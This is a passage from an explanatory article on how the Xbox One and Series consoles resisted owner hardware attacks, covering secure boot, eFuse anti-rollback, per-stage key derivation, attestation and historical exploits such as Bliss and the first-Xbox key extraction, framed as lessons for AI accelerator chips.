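# Why Xbox One and Xbox Series consoles resisted hardware hacking, and what carries over to AI chips

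## What was Microsoft protecting, and why was the console's owner the attacker?

Microsoft released the Xbox One, a home video game console, in November 2013 as the successor to the Xbox 360. It followed with two revised versions, the Xbox One S and Xbox One X, and in 2020 with a new generation, the Xbox Series X and Series S. In normal use these consoles run only software that Microsoft has approved, and they enforce that restriction against their owners, who can open the case, solder wires to the circuit board and keep trying for years. Even so, more than twelve years passed before anyone publicly broke the code the original Xbox One starts from. A designer who wants an AI accelerator (a processor for training and running AI models) to obey licensing terms or location limits against its owner's wishes has a similar problem, and can learn from the console's long public record.

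| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2013 | Xbox One goes on sale |
| 2 August 2016 | Xbox One S goes on sale |
| 7 November 2017 | Xbox One X goes on sale |
| 10 November 2020 | Xbox Series X and Series S go on sale |
| July 2024 | "Collateral Damage", a software attack on one of the operating systems of the Xbox One and Series consoles; Microsoft has patched it |
| March 2026 | "Bliss", an electrical attack on the start-up code of the original 2013 Xbox One; no patch can fix it |

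The Xbox One launched in 13 markets in 2013, and Microsoft's *Xbox One is Biggest Launch in Xbox History* (2013) reports more than a million sales in under 24 hours. The later dates come from Microsoft's *Xbox One S Arrives August 2* (2016), Morris's *Microsoft Looks to Get Back In the Game* (2017), and Microsoft's *Xbox Series S and Xbox Series X launch November 10* (2020). Packet Storm's *CVE-2024-30088* (2024) lists Collateral Damage under 22 July 2024. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen developed Bliss, which TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes as limited to the original console.

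### How a console decides what to run

Before an Xbox runs a program, it checks the program's digital signature. To make the signature, Microsoft computes a hash of the program, a short number that comes out completely different if even one bit of the program changes. It then transforms the hash with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the company, and ships the resulting signature with the program. The console holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them, so an owner who extracts it still can't sign other programs. The console uses this key to recover the approved hash from the signature, computes the program's hash again, and runs the program only if the two match. *Keeping Secrets In Hardware* (Huang, 2002) diagrams this scheme for the first Xbox, launched in 2001.

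Unlike signature checking, encryption requires the console to hold a secret. It makes a game or a piece of system software unreadable to anyone without the key, and the console has to decrypt the data to use it. The console must therefore contain the key, even though the attacker has physical possession of the console.

A signature check is itself software, so owners who can replace it don't need to forge a signature. Secure boot prevents this by having each piece of start-up code check the signature of the next before running it. The first code a chip runs, called the boot ROM, has nothing before it to check it. The factory fixes it in the silicon, so owners can't rewrite it. Microsoft can't either, so a mistake there stays for the life of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the Xbox One's boot ROM belongs to a small security processor,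 which sits on the main chip and starts before the rest of the system.

According to Huang's slides, such a chain holds only if the processor runs trusted code from its first instruction and verifies all code and data before accepting them. The code and the hardware must also be free of bugs, and nobody must be able to tamper with the hardware. A company selling to the public has the least control over that last requirement.

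Signatures also don't expire. If Microsoft finds a vulnerability in version 5 of its system software and fixes it in version 6, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it and bring the vulnerability back. The console therefore needs a record of the oldest version it should accept, and nobody should be able to reverse that record. Chips keep it in eFuses, which are bits that can be changed only once. An update that fixes a serious vulnerability can burn another eFuse, and the start-up code then refuses any software whose version number is lower than the number of burned eFuses. Engineers call this anti-rollback. Chip makers also use eFuses for keys and permanent settings.

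All of this assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and an owner with a soldering iron can interfere with that. A voltage glitch is a deliberate, very brief disturbance of a chip's power supply. Transistors need a steady voltage to settle on the right value before the next clock tick. If the attacker briefly lowers the voltage, some of them don't settle in time, and the processor may skip an instruction or garble it. If that instruction is the one that rejects a bad signature, the attacker can get past the check even though its code has no bugs. Most attempts crash the machine, so the attacker automates the reboot and keeps trying.

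Bliss is an attack of this kind, and TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* compares it with the Reset Glitch Hack that broke the Xbox 360 years earlier. Specialists already knew about the danger. In 2002, Huang recommended that console makers move the secret start-up code onto the processor's own silicon, but noted that attackers could still use the supply voltage or light, as researchers had already done to smartcards.

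### How deep a break goes

"Hacked" can describe very different degrees of success on a console like this. The lowest is control of a single app. *Microsoft Xbox One 10.0.14393.2152* (unknownv2, 2017), published in March 2017, gave a proof of concept that ran code on the console through the engine of Edge, Microsoft's web browser. It was written for one version of the system software, from December 2016, and came with a warning that this access was not enough to start an ordinary Windows program. An attacker at this level can do little more than the compromised app could.

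The kernel is one level further down. It is the core of an operating system, and it allocates memory and controls what each app can access. The Collateral Damage exploit compromised the kernel of SystemOS, but that is only one of the Xbox's operating systems, and it runs apps inside a virtual machine, an isolated software computer within the real one. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reports one developer's view that the exploit was not a jailbreak, since owners get control of the same environment when they switch on the console's developer mode.

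The hypervisor is the software below the operating systems that keeps them apart. Whoever controls it controls both games and apps. The boot ROM is below the hypervisor, at the start of the boot chain. An attacker who takes over the boot ROM is in place before any of the later signature checks run and can turn each of them off. That is why Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, could describe Bliss as a complete compromise of the console, with unsigned code at every level and access to the security processor, so that games and firmware can be decrypted.

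The levels also differ in how Microsoft can respond after a break, which may matter more than depth to a company that expects some attacks to succeed. Gaasedelen's abstract for his conference talk, which appears in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes the apps, the kernel, the hypervisor and the system firmware as both hardened and disposable. Microsoft signs and protects each one separately and ties it to encryption keys that change from version to version. Breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next, so the attacker has to start again when Microsoft ships an update. Microsoft responded to the 2024 exploit this way. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) lists three vulnerable versions of the system software and a patched fourth, and notes that Microsoft also removed the app used to start the attack from its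 store. The boot ROM is the only critical code outside this arrangement.

### How far a break spreads

The harm an attack can do to Microsoft depends partly on how easily it can be repeated on other consoles. An attack that breaks even the deepest layer of a console's security can do little harm if it takes a skilled person a week of work per console, while a shallower attack can be ruinous if anyone can download it. Security engineers use the term class break for an attack that, once found, works on every device of a model with little extra work per device.

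Huang's slides explain how he extracted the secret key from the first Xbox. Microsoft had hidden the start-up code in a ROM inside the southbridge, a support chip separate from the main processor. The code set up the machine, decrypted the next piece of software with the key, and checked only that the result ended in a fixed "magic number". To run this code, the processor had to fetch it over a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Some buses had too many wires, or a layout too obscure to tap. Huang chose one that was very fast but had few wires and a convenient layout. He built a small adapter to connect it to a circuit board he had made for his doctoral thesis, and recorded the traffic. He then sorted the recording, pieced together the contents of the ROM, and found the key in it.

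The key was the same in every Xbox, so anybody who had it could encrypt their own software, put the magic number at the end, and have any Xbox accept it. Huang estimated that a purpose-built tapping board would cost $50 to $100 to make, but only one person needed a board, because one extraction gave the key for every console.

An attacker could also get the decrypted code without the key or any cryptography. The same start-up code took its instructions for configuring the hardware from tables in ordinary flash memory, which it neither decrypted nor verified. Those instructions could read and write memory. Huang credits a hacker known as visor with a method that let the machine power up normally, reset it, and then used altered tables to copy the decrypted code to a place where anyone could read it.

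Weaknesses like these made modchips possible. Modchips are small add-on boards that owners solder into a console to change how it starts. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, argues that the root causes of such attacks were implementation errors and the security architecture itself, and that recent research on tamper detection mostly overlooks these causes. The first Xbox fits this diagnosis because every unit held the same secret and sent it across the circuit board unencrypted. Sensors on the board would have left that design flaw in place.

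Some attacks fall between a class break and an attack that must be repeated from scratch on each console. In a glitch attack, for example, the research happens once and anyone can read about it, but each console still needs its own hardware and soldering. So it helps to distinguish the resources needed to find an attack from those needed to carry it out on each additional console.

### Games pay for the console

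Microsoft secured the console to protect its income from games. Huang estimated in 2002 that the company lost $100 to $200 on each Xbox. It earned about $7 on every game from an outside publisher and three to four times that on each of its own. With one Microsoft game sold for every two from outsiders, the average was $11 to $14 a game, so recovering a $200 loss would take roughly 14 to 18 games. Huang put the break-even point at about 20 games, or over $1,000 of software. By his account, the security only had to be good enough that owners would buy that much software, or about $200 of online services, over the life of the console.

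Microsoft's console economics seem to have changed little since. In May 2021 Lori Wright, a vice president for business development at Xbox, testified in the lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple. She said Microsoft sells its consoles at a loss and answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether it had ever made a profit on one, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft says it has never made a profit*. GeekWire's *Epic v. Apple trial reveals Microsoft never made money off Xbox hardware* adds that the profit comes entirely from software. GameSpot's *Xbox Loses As Much As $200 On Every Xbox It Sells* reports that in 2022 Phil Spencer, then head of Microsoft's gaming business, put the subsidy at $100 to $200 per console. Huang's estimate twenty years earlier was in the same range.

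The word "never" should be treated with caution, because the claim rests on testimony under oath and executives' remarks, and nobody outside the company has seen the accounts for each model and year. Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) reports that Apple kept challenging Wright's testimony and that the judge had begun to ask witnesses for proof. Microsoft had redacted its own figures in an internal analysis of the industry that came up at the trial, and it told Axios that it stood by its witness.

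Piracy is dangerous to a console maker because the money comes from the games, whatever the exact size of the loss on hardware. The same internal analysis, from 2019, estimated that Nintendo earned a 6% margin on its hardware business while Sony lost 34%. Even with a profit on hardware, Nintendo loses a sale whenever somebody plays a copied game. Selling the hardware below cost makes piracy worse, because a buyer who never pays for a game leaves the maker with less money than if they had never bought the console.

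The subsidy creates a second reason to break in, because it makes the console a cheap computer. Huang's list of what Microsoft wanted to prevent includes people turning the Xbox into an ordinary PC, whether to run Windows or Linux or to serve as a controller inside other equipment. The list also includes emulation, meaning playing copied Xbox games on a PC.

A cheat in an online match spoils the game for everyone else in it, all of whom may have paid, whereas a pirate deprives Microsoft and a publisher of one sale. Cheating therefore threatens the subscription income from online play, and a fairly small number of hacked consoles can do disproportionate harm. Huang counted an enjoyable online experience among the purposes of the first Xbox's security before its online service had opened.

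### Chen's threat model

Tony Chen was the engineer who turned these worries into a design for the Xbox One. According to Microsoft's page *Tony Chen*, he was a founding member of the team behind Xbox Live, the company's online gaming service, moved to console security in 2011 "to prevent cheating and piracy", and worked with the chip maker AMD on the new console. An earlier version of the page names him as the development lead for Xbox One security from 2011 to 2013.

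Chen explained the design in public in October 2019, first at the Platform Security Summit in Redmond and then on 24 October at BlueHat Seattle, Microsoft's own security conference. Microsoft's *BlueHat Seattle videos are online* (2019) lists the second talk. In the abstract of *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that makers had designed nearly every console since the first Atari to prevent piracy, and that hackers had modified every one of them to allow it. The Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had by then gone nearly six years without such a break, which he called a first in history. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* summarizes the Redmond talk and comes from 3mdeb, a firmware consultancy whose founder spoke at the same event. Because it is a listener's summary in rather rough English, details that appear only there deserve less weight than Chen's abstract.

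On a console, according to 3mdeb, the owner is the threat, because a modified machine may give an advantage in online games or play games nobody paid for. PC security engineers, by contrast, can assume that the owner is on their side and that the threat comes from outside. Defending a console against its owner goes against one of Microsoft's own old "immutable laws" of security, which holds that a computer no longer belongs to you once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. Weston (2018), another Microsoft engineer, quotes these laws in the slides *Hardening With Hardware*. Underneath he wrote "We aspire to do more", and one of his examples was the glitch protection in the Xbox One X.

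According to Chen, when owners have the whole machine in their hands, the designer can rely only on the main chip. 3mdeb explains that the chip's features measure 28 nanometres, and that changing anything that small costs far more than an owner could hope to gain. Everything off the chip is open to attack. An owner can unplug a component and connect a device that imitates it, so the designer has to assume that attackers have exposed every pin of the chip and are sending it whatever signals they choose.

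Under this assumption, Chen's abstract states, the console can't trust any data it reads from flash memory, the hard drive, or even DRAM, the working memory that holds programs while they run. 3mdeb's notes add the solid-state drive and the optical disc drive to the list. The disc drive matters because there are two ways to play a copied game: make a disc identical to the original, or get the console to accept one that isn't. The second way works if the console trusts the drive, because a doctored drive can report that the disc is genuine.

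The words "even DRAM" are striking because ordinary computers check a program once, when they load it, and then assume it hasn't changed. In 2002, Huang sketched how an owner could exploit that assumption with a device he called Snoop-RAM, a memory module with a reprogrammable chip in the path. The module would return the genuine program while the console ran its checks and a different one the rest of the time. Huang thought it would be fairly cheap to make. He also described how precisely timed pulses on a bus could replace a single instruction on its way to the processor with a jump to the attacker's code, bypassing a signature check without forging a signature. To defend against both attacks, an engineer has to protect data every time it comes back onto the chip, and keep the first code to run and the keys off external wires.

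Huang had also considered encrypting every bus between the chips, but warned that this would greatly increase power consumption and reduce reliability and speed. That may help explain why the first Xbox didn't have this encryption. Eleven years later, Microsoft could build the encryption into a custom chip from AMD.

### Ten games

Chen's team didn't try to defend the console against every possible attack, since no one can. According to 3mdeb's notes, Microsoft required that modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. Chen's abstract doesn't include this figure, so it's best to treat it as a rule of thumb that a listener wrote down. It makes sense as one because a keen player might hope to save roughly the price of ten games, and an owner who had to spend more than that on a modification would do better to buy the games. The figure is also higher than the console's launch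 price of $499.

Under this target, the design has to stop owners with a soldering iron, a cheap programmable board and a lot of patience. It does not have to stop invasive attacks, in which someone removes the chip's packaging and reads or alters the circuits with the instruments that semiconductor makers use to analyse their own products. According to 3mdeb's notes, such methods get past almost any protection. Microsoft assumed that its attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools.

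That assumption is sound as long as each console needs its own invasive treatment, because nobody will pay a laboratory thousands of dollars to avoid buying ten games. It is weaker where one laboratory job helps every owner. According to 3mdeb's notes, Chen told the audience about a group who bought several Xboxes, stripped a chip layer by layer to work out its structure, and mapped where to drill to destroy the parts that enforced security. The expensive analysis needed doing only once, and after that the attack only required drilling at the mapped points. 3mdeb doesn't say which Xbox this was, but a model earlier than the Xbox One is more likely, since Chen's abstract from the same month describes the Xbox One as uncracked.

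The same worry applies to secrets that consoles share. The notes mention a "global key" in the Xbox One that is related to decrypting games and that the system can reach only while the boot ROM is running. Huang's experience with the first Xbox shows how valuable it can be to extract a shared key just once. So when Microsoft excluded laboratory attacks, it was betting on how the cost of an attack would be divided, as well as on how much owners would spend.

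### What an attack costs per console

A simple formula keeps these costs apart. Let R be the research cost of finding an attack and making it work, N the number of devices that attackers then use it on, and c the extra cost of each device, in parts, tools and labour. The attack costs

R/N + c

per device, and it pays when that sum is below V, the value that the attacker gains from one device.

The numbers in this example are invented. A group spends $500,000 on research (R), mostly on skilled labor. Modifying each console then costs $80 (c) for a modchip and an hour of soldering. The owner of a modified console saves $600 (V) by not buying ten games.

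| Consoles modified (N) | Research cost per console (R/N) | Total per console (R/N + c) | Does it pay at V = $600? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $5,080 | No |
| 1,000 | $500 | $580 | Just |
| 100,000 | $5 | $85 | Easily |

The attackers break even at R/(V − c) consoles, which is $500,000 divided by $520, or about 960. Microsoft sold tens of millions. If better engineering had made the research ten times as expensive, the attackers would have needed about 9,600 customers, still a tiny share of the market. Research costs alone do little to protect a mass-market product, because attackers can spread them over so many devices.

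Raising c works much better. If each console needed $650 of equipment and labour, the attack would lose money at any scale, however cheap the research had been. The ten-games target probably means that the modification alone should cost more than $600. In a class break, c is close to zero, so the defender can only try to keep N small or reduce V. Software updates limit N. If a patch in the example leaves only 500 consoles open to attack, the cost per console rises to $1,080 and the attack is no longer profitable. Shutting modified consoles out of online play reduces V, since a console that can't go online is worth much less to many owners.

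The formula assumes that someone has to earn back the research cost, but console hackers often don't. People break consoles for the puzzle, for reputation among other hackers, or to run their own software on a machine they own. When one of them publishes the method, every later owner gets the research for free and only has to weigh c against V.

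## How does the console start, and who holds the keys?

Microsoft can limit an attack with a software update, but only if owners can't undo the update or pretend to have installed it. The Xbox One's start-up sequence makes both difficult. It also controls which keys the console can use at each moment.

3mdeb's notes on Chen's talk record what he said about keys. Gaasedelen's talk covers the earliest boot stages, which he attacked. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* retells Gaasedelen's talk at length, but its excitable style calls for some caution. The main source for the later stages is the Xbox One Research wiki. Its hobbyist contributors examined the console's files from outside and label several of their conclusions as guesses.

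### From the boot ROM to the game

*Bootloaders*, a page by Emily and tuxuser on the Xbox One Research wiki, lists the names and order of the boot stages. Two other pages on the wiki, *Xbox Boot file system* and *FAQ*, explain where the files are stored and what the operating systems do.

| Stage | Where it sits | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM (0SP) | In the silicon | Loads and checks 1SP |
| 1SP and 2SP | Flash memory, in a file called boot.bin | Finish starting the security processor |
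| 2BL, the second bootloader | Flash memory, probably also boot.bin | Starts the rest of the hardware |
| VBI, the virtual boot image | Flash memory, in boot.bin | Starts the hypervisor and the host's kernel |
| Host OS and System OS | Flash memory, one disk image each | Run the hardware, and the menus and apps |
| Game OS | Can come with each game | Runs the game |

When the power comes on, the security processor starts alone while the main processor, an x86 chip like a PC's, stays idle. The CyberSec Guru identifies the security processor as an ARM Cortex-R4, a small embedded core, with two helper circuits for cryptography. 3mdeb calls it a separate chip, but *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, and the retelling of Gaasedelen's talk both place it on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. The location matters because a separate chip would have to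 exchange secrets over wires on the circuit board, where Huang intercepted the first Xbox's key.

The boot ROM holds about 64 kilobytes, some 19 of them executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering. This code copies 1SP from flash into memory on the chip. It has to decrypt 1SP and check its two signatures before running it. One signature uses RSA and the other uses elliptic curves, so a forger would presumably have to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics. The security processor also stores a hash of each boot stage in a special register as a record of what ran, which engineers call measuring.

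Emily and tuxuser describe 0SP, 1SP and 2SP as a single sequence that sets up the security processor, decrypts the later stages, and verifies the console's certificates and fuses, without assigning each task to a stage. The security processor then decrypts the main processor's code, places it in the main processor's memory and releases that processor from reset. 2BL then starts the remaining hardware and loads the VBI. Somewhere between the two, the console also loads software into the streaming crypto processor, the circuit that encrypts and decrypts bulk data, though Emily and tuxuser mark the exact moment as unknown.

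In the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a commenter called mike_hearn explains why the console starts in so many stages. Almost nothing works at the first instruction, not even main memory, so the first program has to be small. Each stage switches on more hardware, which makes room for a larger program. The stages also help security, because Microsoft can replace any code that moves out of the boot ROM and into flash.

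The VBI for the host holds a kernel and the hypervisor, according to Xbox One Research's *VBI*. The wiki describes the hypervisor as probably a heavily modified relative of Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualization software for PCs and servers. Host OS, a small operating system of about 90 megabytes, runs on top of the hypervisor, manages the hardware and starts the virtual machines. System OS runs the dashboard and the apps. The console creates a fresh copy of Game OS every time a game starts. Xbox One Research notes that each game can bring its own version, so the last stage of the boot chain can differ between games.

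The operating systems arrive as read-only disk images. 3mdeb reports that the console checks their integrity at start-up, that its writable partitions start empty, and that each update replaces a whole image rather than editing it. An attacker who breaks into the running system therefore finds it hard to make changes that survive a restart. Restarting the console returns it to software that Microsoft signed, and the attacker has to break in again.

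### Keys that every console shares, and keys that only one has

Some of the secrets in a console have to be the same in every unit, because an update is one file that goes to millions of machines. If each console had only its own key, Microsoft would need to encrypt a separate copy of the update for each console.

The global key from 3mdeb's notes meets this need, because Microsoft can use it to encrypt the first bootloader that the boot ROM loads. The key is accessible only during the boot ROM stage, when the only program running is a few kilobytes of code that Microsoft wrote and the owner can't alter. A shared secret is still as dangerous as it was on the first Xbox, but an attacker has only a fraction of a second at each start to steal it.

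A key unique to one console can protect data that no other machine needs to read. The Xbox 360 already had such keys, and its processor has 768 eFuses for individual keys and for revoking old software, according to icode4.coffee, a blog on console hardware. According to the wiki, the Xbox One's security processor probably also takes its keys from fuses. An attacker who extracts an individual key compromises only that console and has to repeat the work for the next, which raises c in the cost formula.

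*Individualized per device initialization of computing devices* (Lange, Poulos and Tan, 2014), a Microsoft patent, takes the idea further. It proposes using a secret from each device to alter at least part of the initialization program that all consoles of a type share, so that every console ends up with its own version. An attack built for one console's version would then not work on another without changes. The patent doesn't prove that Microsoft used this method in its consoles. The wiki lists two of the files in flash as specific to one console, the file with its identity certificate and the file with its permissions. It lists the operating system images as not console-specific, and boot.bin, which holds the bootloaders, as "unknown".

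Emily and colleagues think the Xbox One's security processor keeps keys in numbered slots, much as the Xbox 360 did, except that only code on the security processor can use them. The Xbox 360's operating system could get at the keys, but the Xbox One's Host OS has to send the security processor a request and wait for the answer.

Some lesser keys do seem to leave the security processor. When Host OS opens an encrypted disk image, it apparently sends the image's header to the security processor, which decrypts the content key inside and returns it. The same source presents this as an assumption. The *FAQ* adds that some content keys may sit in the kernels' memory, although it calls this hard to determine. If they do, an attacker in the kernel could take the key to a particular game, but not the deeper keys that protect the next one.

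Developers need to run code that Microsoft hasn't approved for sale, so Microsoft uses separate keys for development. The wiki calls retail keys green and development keys red. A console that starts in developer mode loads only the red keys, so unapproved programs never run while the retail keys are loaded. There are two sets of red keys, but one is no longer used, which the wiki attributes to leaks over the years. Leaked development keys are a nuisance for Microsoft, but they don't decrypt retail games.

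Microsoft can exempt an individual console from some of the normal rules by issuing it a signed file called a capability certificate. Xbox One Research's *Devkits* explains that each certificate names one chip's identity number, so it won't work on another console, and changing it breaks the signature. The most common kind, for the developer mode that cost about $20, expires every week. The highest standard kind lets its holder run custom code on the security processor, including other versions of 1SP and 2BL. Microsoft mostly prepares those consoles from factory boards whose security processors it hasn't yet programmed.

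### Keys that disappear

Chen's team also limited when the console could use each key. According to 3mdeb, a key is available only at the stage that needs it, and not again until the next restart. If an attacker takes over the hypervisor, the keys that decrypted 1SP are already out of reach.

The Nintendo Switch, a rival console, has a well-documented version of this. Switchbrew's *Boot sequence*, a page on a hobbyist wiki, lists the order in which the Switch's start-up code fills and clears its key slots. The code uses a start-up key and other secrets to compute the keys that later software will need, then wipes the start-up key's slot. Later software can use the computed keys but can't recompute them, because the start-up key is gone.

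Clearing keys only protects earlier boot stages from later ones. An attacker who gets in before the wipe can use any key still in the slots.

### A key that depends on the software

The keys that change with each version branch from a common root, in what Gaasedelen's abstract at Thinkst calls a "morphing key tree". 3mdeb found the approach very similar to RIoT, a Microsoft design for connected devices, which Microsoft associates with DICE, an industry standard. In DICE, the hardware combines a secret in the chip with a hash of the first replaceable program, then passes on the result but hides the secret. Chen said that Azure Sphere, Microsoft's secure platform for connected devices, shares the Xbox's architecture, but 3mdeb could not verify this.

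The following model captures the principle, although it isn't Microsoft's own formula. Let K be the current key and h the hash of the next piece of software. The console computes

new K = F(K, h)

and erases the old K. F must be a one-way function, meaning that it's easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result depends on the original secret and on every piece of software so far, in order.

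As a small example, suppose F adds K and h, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. This F is far too weak for real use, but easy to check with a calculator. The chip's secret is 123, and stages A, B and C have the hashes 456, 789 and 250. For stage A, 123 + 456 is 579, its square is 335,241, and the remainder is 249. The console then repeats the calculation with 249 and stage B's hash, and uses that result with stage C's hash.

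Now suppose an owner changes a single instruction in stage B, and its hash becomes, say, 305.

| After stage | Hash, genuine | Key, genuine | Hash, B altered | Key, B altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 249 | 456 | 249 |
| B | 789 | 684 | 305 | 837 |
| C | 250 | 978 | 250 | 124 |

The key after stage C is wrong even though the owner didn't touch C, because the change in B carries forward. If Microsoft encrypted a game for the key 978, the altered console tries to decrypt it with 124 and gets gibberish.

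This has an advantage over a signature check. A glitch may skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature, but skipping an instruction can't turn 124 into 978. Deleting the code that rejects a bad version isn't enough either, because the attacker still needs the right key.

An official update also changes the keys, but Microsoft knows the new ones in advance because it wrote the software. If it releases a corrected stage B with the hash 630, the keys after B and C become 963 and 794, and Microsoft can encrypt new games for 794. An attacker who broke into stage C of the previous version and copied the key 978 can still open old games with it, but not the new ones. With a proper one-way function, the attacker also can't work back from 978 to 249 or 123. New software still has to open old games, which a designer can arrange by including the older keys in the update, encrypted under the new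 one.

The starting secret determines which consoles can open an encrypted file. If the secret is shared, all consoles running the same software derive the same final key, 794, so one encrypted file works on all of them. If it's unique to each console, the final key works only on that console with that software, which is useful for protecting saved data or credentials.

The scheme works only if each stage enters the correct hash of the next. Stage A computes the hash of stage B, so an attacker who controls A can run a modified B, enter the genuine B's hash (789) into the calculation, and still get the correct keys. Each stage is therefore only as trustworthy as the one that measured it, in a chain that starts with the boot ROM, which nothing measures.

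### Stopping a return to old software

Changing the keys between versions doesn't stop owners from reinstalling an old version, because its hashes are correct and lead to the old keys. The eFuse counter is meant to prevent that.

Microsoft had used such counters on the Xbox 360. Free60, a hobbyist project on that console, reports that the console had enough eFuses for roughly 80 updates. Microsoft at first meant to burn one only when an update fixed a critical vulnerability, but later burned one with every update. One of the bootloaders in flash contained a matching counter, and the console would not start if the two differed. But an owner who had learned the processor's individual key could decrypt that bootloader and bypass the comparison. The Xbox One restricts keys to the security processor, which is a sensible response because a counter protects little if the owner can rewrite the data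 it is checked against.

According to 3mdeb, the Xbox One's security processor enforces both the counter and the revocation of old code. The VBI header, as decoded on the wiki, also has a field named "MinimumVersion". Judging only by its name, this field may be another barrier against old software. Some development consoles carry a certificate that lets them ignore requests to burn eFuses, presumably because developers may need to go back to an earlier version. This implies that ordinary consoles cannot ignore such requests.

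An ordinary counter in flash wouldn't be enough, because an owner with a flash programmer can change it but can't restore a burned eFuse. The Xbox One's flash can hold up to three tables of files, each with a sequence number, and the console uses the table with the highest number to help it find the latest installation. The owner can write any number there, and the sequence number starts again at zero after 255 anyway.

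The eFuse counter only affects consoles that install the update. An owner who hears about a vulnerability in time can disconnect the console and keep the old version indefinitely. Microsoft can still put pressure on that owner through its online service.

### How Xbox Live can refuse a console

Attestation lets Xbox Live detect when an altered console falsely reports what software it started. It relies on the registers that record a hash of each boot stage. 3mdeb compares these to the platform configuration registers (PCRs) of a TPM, the security chip found in many PCs.

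A PCR has an unusual property: software can add to it but can't set it to a value of its choice. Lecture slides from Stanford give the rule for the TPM. At start-up the register has a known value such as zero, and each new measurement D changes it as follows:

PCR ← SHA-1(PCR ‖ D)

The symbol ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end, and SHA-1 is the hash function those TPMs used. To erase an unwelcome entry, an attacker would have to find another measurement that brings the register back to the expected value, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound.

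If the toy function starts from zero instead of the secret 123, the three genuine stages leave 507 in the register. With the altered stage B, the register ends at 206. Unlike the key, neither number is secret, because anyone who knows the software can compute them. The console therefore also has to prove that the number came from its register.

A TPM does this with a private key that it receives at manufacture and never releases. Usually, the server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the contents of its registers. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier answer. The server then checks that the key belongs to a genuine device and compares the registers with the values for software it accepts.

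The Xbox One has the parts for the same procedure: hash registers, a protected processor, and a certificate in each console that identifies it. It is an inference that Xbox Live combines them in exactly this way. However, mike_hearn, a commenter in crtasm's thread, states that the console proves to Microsoft's servers that it is genuine and in a secure state, and that the servers can detect whether it has installed an update. Microsoft can then refuse consoles that are fake, have altered software, or are out of date. It can also ban a single console, because each has its own identity.

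The 2017 browser exploit ran into this obstacle. According to the wiki, Edge would communicate with the internet, or even a local network, only if the console had a valid connection to Xbox Live, which required the latest mandatory update. An owner therefore couldn't load the exploit through the browser while staying offline on the vulnerable version.

Attestation can't stop someone who is content to play old games offline. But that person loses online play and, over time, may also be shut out of new releases if a console on old software lacks the keys for them.

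### Why only the boot ROM is beyond repair

Together these measures let Microsoft recover from most failures. If someone finds a flaw in 2BL, for example, Microsoft can write and sign a corrected version, which leads to new keys. Consoles that install it burn an eFuse and can't return to the old version. Microsoft can bar the remaining consoles from Xbox Live and encrypt later games so that the flawed version can't decrypt them. The same procedure works for the VBI, the hypervisor and the operating systems. It even works for 1SP and 2SP, which run on the security processor, because they are also stored in rewritable flash.

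According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen said that a bug in the boot ROM was the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. This is partly because nobody can rewrite the ROM in a finished chip, but the ROM's position in the boot chain is just as important.

Burning more eFuses to advance the counter doesn't block Gaasedelen's attack, because the attack succeeds before the console checks whether its code has been revoked. It also succeeds before the one-way calculations that produce the later keys. In the toy example, the attacker gets in while the console still holds the secret 123, before it calculates the final key 978. Whatever Microsoft changes in stages A, B and C, the attacker can put the new hashes through the same calculation to get the new keys.

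Key slots that nobody can read protect the keys from being copied, but they don't stop an attacker from using the keys if he can send commands to the cryptographic circuit. The CyberSec Guru says Gaasedelen obtained "oracle access" to this circuit, meaning that he could have it decrypt data for him. He used this access to decrypt 1SP, 2SP, 2BL and the firmware of the streaming crypto processor.

This also weakens attestation. The boot ROM makes the first measurement, so an attacker who controls it can record the genuine hashes while running other code. mike_hearn thinks an attacker with this control can run anything without remote detection, except that Microsoft can still see that the console is a 2013 model. Later in the same thread he is less categorical, and expects that Microsoft could add further software checks that hackers would have to keep catching up with. Those checks would be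 ordinary software on a machine whose lowest layer the attacker controls, so they could only make cheating more laborious. The only reliable server-side remedy left would be to refuse every 2013 model, including those whose owners never opened the case.

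## How is data protected once it leaves the chip?

Secure boot checks software when the console loads it. The main chip has far too little memory to hold all that software, so the console keeps games on a disc or drive, system images in flash memory, and running programs in DRAM. Everything the processor uses has to cross the circuit board to reach it, and an owner can read or change it on the way. The bus that Huang tapped on the first Xbox had only ten signals to record, and the bare circuit board for his tap cost $33.

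Huang didn't probe the DRAM, because he would have had to connect to 128 data pins at once through four adapters costing about $600 each. He didn't expect that to deter everyone. He cited a rumour that PlayStation 2 hackers changed programs in memory while the console was running, and suggested that a console could make this harder by regularly hashing its critical code in memory. Chen and his team assumed that attackers control the DRAM.

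### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can mean confidentiality, integrity or freshness, and a console may offer one without the others. Gueron (2016) names these three properties in describing the circuit that Intel built to protect traffic between its processors and DRAM.

Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory learns nothing about its contents. It fails if the console leaves a game's decryption key unencrypted in DRAM, where a tap can copy it. Gueron's strict definition requires snapshots of the encrypted memory, from different addresses and times, to look like random data. Encryption doesn't meet that definition if it always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext (encrypted data), because an observer can tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Wilke exploited this weakness on server processors. Even Intel's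 circuit doesn't hide when the processor writes to memory, or to which address.

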